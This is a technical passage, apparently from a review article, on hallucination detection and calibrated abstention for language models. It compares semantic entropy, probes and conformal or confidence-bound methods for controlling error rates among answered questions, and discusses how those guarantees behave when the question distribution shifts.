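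In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied confident errors separately. They drew 15 samples per question at temperature 0.5 and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the temperature-zero answer. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer of the other errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models grow, and checking whether samples agree cannot detect them.

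This finding is about model size within one or two generations and may not apply to progress between generations. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's errors of all kinds make up at most 7.8% of the TriviaQA questions in *I-CALM*, compared with roughly 12% for the 2023 Gemini Pro's confident errors alone. The comparison is rough because the questions and grading differ, but it suggests that confident errors can become rarer.

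Tan and colleagues then measured how well several scores separate each kind of error from correct answers. *Semantic entropy*, from Kuhn and colleagues, measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings, and is zero when they all agree. *P(True)* is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes the text. The cross-model version adds a second probe, which uses the activations of a different model as it processes the same answer. The ranges below are for TriviaQA and cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

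| Score | AUROC on self-consistent errors | AUROC on other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.49–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.68–0.75 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44–0.52 | 0.91–0.92 |
| Probe | 0.79–0.86 | 0.91–0.96 |
| Cross-model probe | 0.85–0.93 | 0.94–0.98 |

The result for semantic entropy is close to true by definition. An error counts as self-consistent only if all the samples agree, so its entropy is about zero, and no correct answer can score better. Answer probability does slightly better than semantic entropy on self-consistent errors for all four models, as the 2024 results suggest it would, and the probes do far better. The second model helps because different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

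Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error, which is one reason for caution. The probe in the self-consistent column was trained with only self-consistent errors as its examples of wrong answers, but a deployed probe would have to handle both kinds at once.

### Probes against agreement in 2026

Two studies from 2026 test probes in that more realistic setting, and the advantage over agreement mostly disappears.

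In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and two medical datasets, BioASQ and MedicalQA. Their probe uses the model's activations just before it starts to answer, so the system can decline without generating anything. As in the 2024 tests, many answers had the same score. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, a large group of answers, some correct and some wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. The probe gave the answers in this group different scores, often rating the wrong ones as riskier.

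On average, though, semantic entropy was still the best single score on all three datasets:

| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability per token | 0.646 | 0.662 | 0.622 |
| Probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |

In the detailed results from Phillips and colleagues, combining semantic entropy with the probe gives a higher AUROC than semantic entropy alone in 5 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, but they recommend combining entropy with the probe and describe the gains as consistent. The combination raises AUROC for Qwen on all three datasets (from 0.844 to 0.910 on TriviaQA) and for Gemma 3 4B on two, but lowers it for Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B on every dataset. Many of these differences are small enough to be noise, since each test set had about 150 questions. The combination seems to be a more reliable improvement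 over scores that don't require sampling.

AUROC is an imperfect measure for abstention because it averages over all thresholds, while a system with a strict error target gives only its most confident answers. Phillips and colleagues found that, with the entropy scores alone, no threshold brought Ministral 8B's error rate among its BioASQ answers down to 15% while still letting it answer a meaningful share of the questions. Adding the probe reduced the lowest achievable error rate, even though it also slightly reduced the AUROC of semantic entropy (from 0.811 to 0.791). A similar limit made the system abstain when it used the match count in the 2024 tests.

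Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared scores on much larger test sets, of 3,610 to 11,313 questions. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, another set of factual questions. Their baseline was TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to say "I don't know". They set the threshold for each score so that the system answered as many questions as the TruthRL model did, then measured what share of the declined answers were wrong. Averaged over the nine pairings of model and dataset, that share was 59.5% for log-probability, 74.8% for P(True), 84.6% for semantic entropy and 84.3% for TruthRL. With a threshold on semantic entropy, a model not trained to abstain therefore chose what to decline about as well as one that was.

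Log-probability did especially badly on TriviaQA, the dataset where it had looked competitive in 2024. With Qwen2.5-7B, 43.8% of the answers it declined were wrong, compared with 86.8% for semantic entropy. Judging from the published figures, the model got about 40% of these questions wrong overall, so declining at random would have been nearly as good. A likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues had their models reason before answering and scored only the tokens of the final answer. Once a model has reasoned its way to a name, it will write that name with high probability whether or not the name is correct. They also averaged over tokens, which discards the information in an answer's length. The 2024 result for log-probability on short answers may therefore not apply to models that reason first.

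Semantic entropy and a probe performed almost equally well. At TruthRL's answer rate, the error rate among answers averaged 31.3% with semantic entropy and 31.5% with the probe. Even at the lower answer rates of another trained model, where confident errors should matter most, semantic entropy did slightly better, at 24.6% against 26.1%. Temperature may explain part of the difference from Tan and colleagues' results. Zhang and colleagues sampled at 1.0 instead of 0.5, and more randomness will make samples disagree on some questions where they would otherwise all give the same wrong answer.

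The probe did outperform semantic entropy after Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make the models more accurate. When each method answered as often as TruthRL, the share of answers that were wrong fell to 27.4% with semantic entropy and 26.0% with the probe. The training often weakened signals taken from the model's outputs, most of all for Llama-3.1-8B, while a probe refitted to the new activations kept most of its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Developers now routinely train models this way, which counts in favour of probes.

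Unlike the match count, probes need access to a model's activations, which users of a closed model such as Gemini don't have, and their own labelled questions for training. Phillips and colleagues trained theirs on 700 questions per dataset, and Zhang and colleagues used up to 10,000. To keep the conformal guarantee, a user would have to label a separate set for calibration. A probe is more accurate on the questions it was trained on, so a threshold set on those questions would be too lenient for new ones.

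## 2024 to 2026: the error rate among answers, and questions of a new kind

Conformal abstention bounds the hallucination risk. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that the error rate among answers is more useful to a user, because someone who receives an answer already knows that the system did not decline.

The 2024 results on TriviaQA show how far apart the two can be. With the expected match count and a 10% target, about 20% of the system's answers were wrong. At the looser 20% target, about 16% were wrong, and with almost no abstention the figure was roughly 20%. The system met the 10% target by answering less, not by answering better. (These are ratios of averages from 200 test questions. At the stricter target the system gave only about 70 answers, which puts the standard error near 5 points, so the difference between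 16% and 20% could be chance.)

The same gap appears in newer work. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, applied conformal risk control to Qwen3-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO and Omni-MATH, with a 4,000-token limit on each solution. Their confidence score comes from a single solution and averages over the 10% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, using only the text after the model stops thinking. They state that their target counts wrong answers over all problems and differs from the error rate among answers. Dividing the rate of wrong answers over all problems by the share of problems answered gives the error rate among answers, shown in the last column below.

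| Test | Target risk | Hallucination risk | Share answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, expected match count | 10% | 7.1% | 35% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, expected match count | 20% | 14.2% | 88% | 16% |
| TriviaQA, log-probability | 10% | 6.2% | 46% | 13% |
| TriviaQA, log-probability | 20% | 14.3% | 63% | 23% |
| DAPO, Chen and Li | 6.5% | 7.1% | 41% | 17% |
| Omni-MATH, Chen and Li | 6.5% | 5.8% | 22% | 26% |

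On Omni-MATH the system met a 6.5% target, and about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

Hallucination risk is still the right quantity for some purposes. If a company handles 10,000 questions a day and pays for each mistake, a 6.5% target limits the expected number of mistakes to 650 a day, however many questions the system declines. But the target is little help to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

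### Why conformal risk control does not carry over

Suppose a system gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong. If a higher threshold removes 20 correct answers and no wrong ones, 10 of the remaining 80 are wrong, and the error rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. The rate isn't monotone in the threshold, so the proof of conformal risk control doesn't cover it.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, rewrite the target, an error rate of at most $\alpha$ among answers, as an average loss of at most zero. A wrong answer contributes $1-\alpha$ to the loss, a correct answer $-\alpha$ and a refusal 0. Declining a wrong answer therefore lowers the average loss, but declining a correct one raises it.

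One could keep the shape of the old rule anyway and count only the answered questions, choosing the most permissive threshold for which

$$\text{wrong answers}+1\ \le\ \alpha\times\text{answers given}.$$

An earlier method called LEC does this. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed case where it fails, with independent draws, 25 calibration questions and a 20% target. The error rate among answers, calculated exactly rather than simulated, was 20.8%. The excess is small, but it means that nobody can prove the rule valid without adding something to it.

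Lin and Dong also require every stricter threshold to satisfy the condition, which excludes thresholds that pass by chance. Their guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the system answered 46.2% of the questions, and on average 14.3% of those answers were wrong, against a target of 15%.

### Confidence bounds on the answers given

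The more established remedy is to put an upper confidence bound on the error rate among answers at each threshold, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did for images. *COIN*, which Wang, Duan and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, does this for language models with the Clopper–Pearson bound. The calculation is the binomial one from upper-bound calibration, but it counts only the questions the system would answer.

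For a 10% target and $\delta=0.05$, the system therefore needs at least 29 accepted answers if all of them are correct, or 46 if one is wrong. If it answers a third of the questions, 29 accepted answers require nearly 90 calibration questions.

With a 15% target error rate and half the data used for calibration, an average of 12.6% of the answers that COIN accepted from Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA were wrong. With only a tenth of the data used for calibration, the bound was looser and the error rate fell to 10.2%.

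Searching over many thresholds again needs a correction. One option, as before, is to divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. Another is to test the thresholds in an order set in advance, starting with the strictest, and stop at the first failure. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses the second option and notes that it does not assume monotonicity. The scan has to start at a threshold that accepts a reasonable number of answers, because with one accepted answer the Clopper–Pearson bound is at least 95%.

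Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use the first option to prove the guarantee for their method, CIC, but leave the correction out of their experiments, where they say they use the fixed-order test instead. However, their printed algorithm goes through every calibration score at the full $\delta$ and keeps the most permissive threshold that passes, even if stricter ones have failed. The proof therefore doesn't cover the results, although they look fine. For Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA with a 10% target, the system answered 51.7% of the questions and got 8.6% of those answers wrong. Without abstention, 16.3% of the answers were wrong.

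That last number is suspiciously low for such a small model. Both studies count an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference passes a cut-off, which is 0.7 for COIN and 0.6 for CIC. Qwen2.5-14B gets only 8.8% of TriviaQA wrong by CIC's measure when it answers every question, while 19.1% of its accepted answers were wrong by COIN's measure at the loosest target. Different prompts or questions may explain some of this gap, but the lower cut-off probably counts many wrong answers as correct. A bound on the error rate among answers depends on the match function as much as a bound on hallucination risk does.

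### Stability arguments

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* also puts a number on how stable the threshold rule is for the error rate among answers. If we rank the cases by confidence, let $K$ be the largest number of places that the threshold moves when any single case drops out. The average loss then exceeds its target by at most

$$\beta=\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

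$K$ tends to be small if the score ranks answers well, because the running error rate then crosses $\alpha$ once and moves away. It can be large if the error rate stays near $\alpha$ over a long stretch of thresholds. In a test on ImageNet photographs with 1,000 calibration images, resampling the calibration data gave an estimate of only 0.006 for $\beta$, though no theorem yet shows that such an estimate is safe. The uncorrected rule's accuracy in that test was slightly below its 90% target.

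Under the loss bound, the share of questions answered wrongly, minus $\alpha$ times the share answered, is at most $\beta$. Dividing by the share answered shows that the error rate among answers exceeds $\alpha$ by at most $\beta$ divided by that share. For a system that answers a third of the questions, a $\beta$ of 0.6 points therefore allows an excess of 1.8 points. The corollary in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* leaves out this division, which Wang, Ye and colleagues make explicit.

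Their own method removes the excess by building up a reserve. It first uses separate labelled questions to find a cautious threshold, the anchor, whose error rate is demonstrably below the target. The reserve $\eta$ is the share of questions answered at the anchor times the gap between the target and the error rate there. The method may then loosen the threshold, but only past a limited number $h$ of further calibration questions. In the worst case, every extra answer is wrong and costs $1-\alpha$, so the reserve has to cover the cost:

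$$(1-\alpha)\,h\ \le\ (n+1)\,\eta ,$$

apart from a small correction for the chance that the anchor looks bad on the calibration set. Say the anchor answers 60% of the questions with a 10% error rate, and the target is 20%. The reserve is $0.6\times0.1=0.06$, and with 1,000 calibration questions the threshold can move past 75 more.

In practice the method is cautious. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with Qwen2.5-32B and a 20% target, the share of questions answered rose from 67.25% at the anchor to 77.52%, and only 7.76% of the answers were wrong. The model would have been wrong on about 16% of the questions if it had answered them all, so it could have met the target without declining any, but the method declined more than a fifth. Choosing the anchor to answer as many questions as possible, instead of to have the largest reserve, brought the share answered to 99.97%. On TriviaQA,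 the share answered by the same model rose only from 37.15% to 38.96%.

Baselines built on *Learn then Test* kept more answers than the anchored method in 51 of 60 comparisons. They also give a high-probability guarantee for the threshold in use, whereas the anchored method controls an average over calibration sets. For now, a confidence bound is the better choice for bounding the error rate among answers.

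### An estimate in place of the true accuracy

Xu and colleagues propose a guarantee of their own for the quantity they prefer. The user picks the share $s$ of questions that the system should answer, and the threshold is the matching quantile of the calibration scores. If the model gets $c$ of the $n$ calibration questions right, and the threshold keeps roughly a share $r$ of those correct answers, they state that

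$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{answered})\ \ge\ \frac{r}{s+\frac{1}{n+1}}\cdot\frac{c}{n}.$$

This is Bayes' rule with bounds substituted for two of its terms. The third term should be the probability that the model answers a new question correctly. Xu and colleagues write that exchangeability makes this equal to $c/n$, but $c/n$ is the model's accuracy on one calibration sample, and its true accuracy can be higher or lower.

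If a model is right half the time and its score carries no information, exactly half of its answers are correct at any threshold. With 100 calibration questions and the threshold at the least confident of their scores, the formula gives about $c/100$ minus one point. This exceeds 50% whenever $c$ is 51 or more, which happens for 46% of calibration sets. The formula holds on average, at about 49%, which fits the experiment in which Xu and colleagues found their bound satisfied. But a user who calibrates only once has a fair chance of getting a number that is too high. Replacing $c/n$ with a lower confidence limit would fix this step but weaken the claim. With 50 correct answers out of 100, the lower limit on accuracy is only about 41% at 95% confidence.

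Their method also makes the user choose how often the system answers and then learn how reliable it is, rather than the reverse. This is awkward if the application has a fixed tolerance for errors. Its confidence score looks more useful. The score is a trained classifier that measures how the model's internal layers change its representation of the text. With Gemma 3 4B, it had the highest AUROC on all six datasets in the main comparison, from 0.71 to 0.86, but an average of 25% of the answers were still wrong.

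### The least a system must decline

Some targets are out of reach without many refusals, whatever the method. Let $\mu$ be the model's error rate when it answers everything. Each refusal removes at most one error, so bringing the hallucination risk down to $\alpha$ requires

$$\text{abstention rate}\ \ge\ \mu-\alpha .$$

For the error rate among answers, let $p$ be the share of questions answered. At most $\alpha p$ of all questions can be answered wrongly, and at most $1-p$ can be questions that the model would have got wrong but declined. Together these must account for every error, so $\mu\le\alpha p+(1-p)$, which rearranges to

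$$\text{abstention rate}\ \ge\ \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Kotte gives this second bound and applies it to various open models. On TriviaQA, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters had an average error rate of 44.1%, so they must decline at least 37.9% of the questions to meet a 10% target, or 34.1% if the target is for hallucination risk. Kotte counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference, and this treated some correct answers as errors. With Dong and Shinnou's error rate of 16.3% for Qwen2.5-3B, the 37.9% minimum would fall to 7%, so the choice of match function can matter more here than the choice of calibration method.

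The two minimums are close because both assume a perfect score, with which the system declines only questions it would answer wrongly. A useless score amounts to declining at random, which leaves the error rate among answers at 44.1%. The system can then meet a 10% target for that rate only by never answering, but it can meet a 10% target for hallucination risk by declining 77% of the questions. The older guarantee is therefore much easier to obtain, and meeting it shows little about the answers.

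Real scores fall in between. Agreement scores can make a system withhold correct answers, partly because a question can have many of them. A model asked ten times to name a city in France may name ten different cities, all correct, and a system that counts only exact matches would decline to answer. The guarantee still holds, since the system has made no error, but declining has no benefit.

The best of Kotte's three confidence bounds found a valid threshold in 80 of the 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets up to 20%. Most of the failures were on tasks where $\mu$ was well above the target. Extracting data into a fixed format, where the error rate was about 3%, needed no abstention.

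### When the new questions differ

All of these guarantees assume that calibration questions and new questions are exchangeable, but ordinary use can break this assumption. Users may ask about topics that the calibration set doesn't cover. The users may also change, for example when a tool tested by specialists opens to the public, or they may start asking harder questions once they trust the tool. Updating the model also breaks the assumption, even if the questions stay the same, because the scores and errors then come from a different model. Dong and Shinnou explicitly assume a fixed model with fixed sampling settings.

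Even without any change, the guarantee holds only on average across all questions. Suppose 95% of questions are everyday ones, of which the system answers 8% wrongly, and 5% are about drug doses, of which it answers 40% wrongly. The overall hallucination risk is 9.6%, which meets a 10% target. Separate thresholds for each group would fix this, but each group then needs its own labelled questions, at least 9 for a 10% target and many more for a useful threshold. Overlapping groups, such as those defined by race and sex, are harder to handle. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* treats a related problem by adjusting predictions of reoffending so that they are nearly unbiased for five overlapping groups at once. The bound is looser for rarer groups.

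Kotte tested abrupt changes in the questions by setting a threshold on one dataset and using it on another, either from TriviaQA to Natural Questions or between collections of text in which the model has to find names. The target was a 10% error rate among answers. The fixed threshold missed it in 14 of 16 runs, and in the other two the system declined nearly everything. The test was severe, because the models' error rates on the new data were between 40% and 84%. A system could still have met the target by declining enough questions, but a threshold fixed on the old data could not adjust.

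If the change happens only once, the simplest solution is to recalibrate. Chen and Li trained their solver on DAPO, then set a new threshold using a few hundred labelled Omni-MATH problems. For Qwen3-8B with the 4,000-token limit, this reduced wrong answers from 30.3% to 5.8% of all problems without retraining.

Reweighting the calibration set can avoid the need for new labels if only the mix of questions has changed. If medical questions made up 10% of the calibration set but make up half of the new questions, each medical question gets a weight of 5 and each other question a weight of 5/9. Estimating the new mix requires unlabelled new questions, and the model must be as accurate on each kind of question as before. The effective sample shrinks, because 10 questions in a set of 100 now carry half the weight. Reweighting cannot help with a kind of question that the calibration set lacks,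 and Kotte points out that it cannot reduce abstention below the minimum rate.

Online updating adjusts the threshold after every question:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\gamma(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is 1 after a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. (Kotte prints the opposite sign, which would loosen the threshold after errors. This is presumably a misprint, given how well the method did under gradual change.) The method needs to know whether each answer it gave was correct, but needs no labels for declined questions. When the test questions came from later in the same dataset, a fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 cases and the updated one in 1 of 25.

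Updating the threshold missed the target in 14 of the 16 transfers between datasets at every step size, as many as a fixed threshold did. This is partly because updating aims to control hallucination risk rather than the error rate among answers, but even the hallucination risk was too high in 11 runs. Adding up the steps shows that the average loss after $T$ questions can differ from $\alpha$ by up to $1/(\gamma T)$ when scores run from 0 to 1. With Kotte's step size of $\gamma = 0.01$, that is 10 percentage points after 1,000 questions.

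A stricter monitor met the target in all 16 runs. It accumulates evidence about the error rate at each threshold and releases an answer only while at least one threshold has enough evidence in its favour. On data where the target was achievable, it still answered 65% to 97% of the questions. However, it needs the correct answer to every question, including those it declined. Kotte proves that feedback on released answers alone cannot give such a guarantee under arbitrary change. A system that has declined every new question has no labels for them, so it cannot tell whether its answers would be right, and its first answer carries an unknown risk of error. The monitor therefore suits settings where an automatic check or a human reviewer supplies the correct answers anyway. For open questions from the public, those labels are expensive, and they are hardest to get for the questions the model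 is most likely to get wrong.
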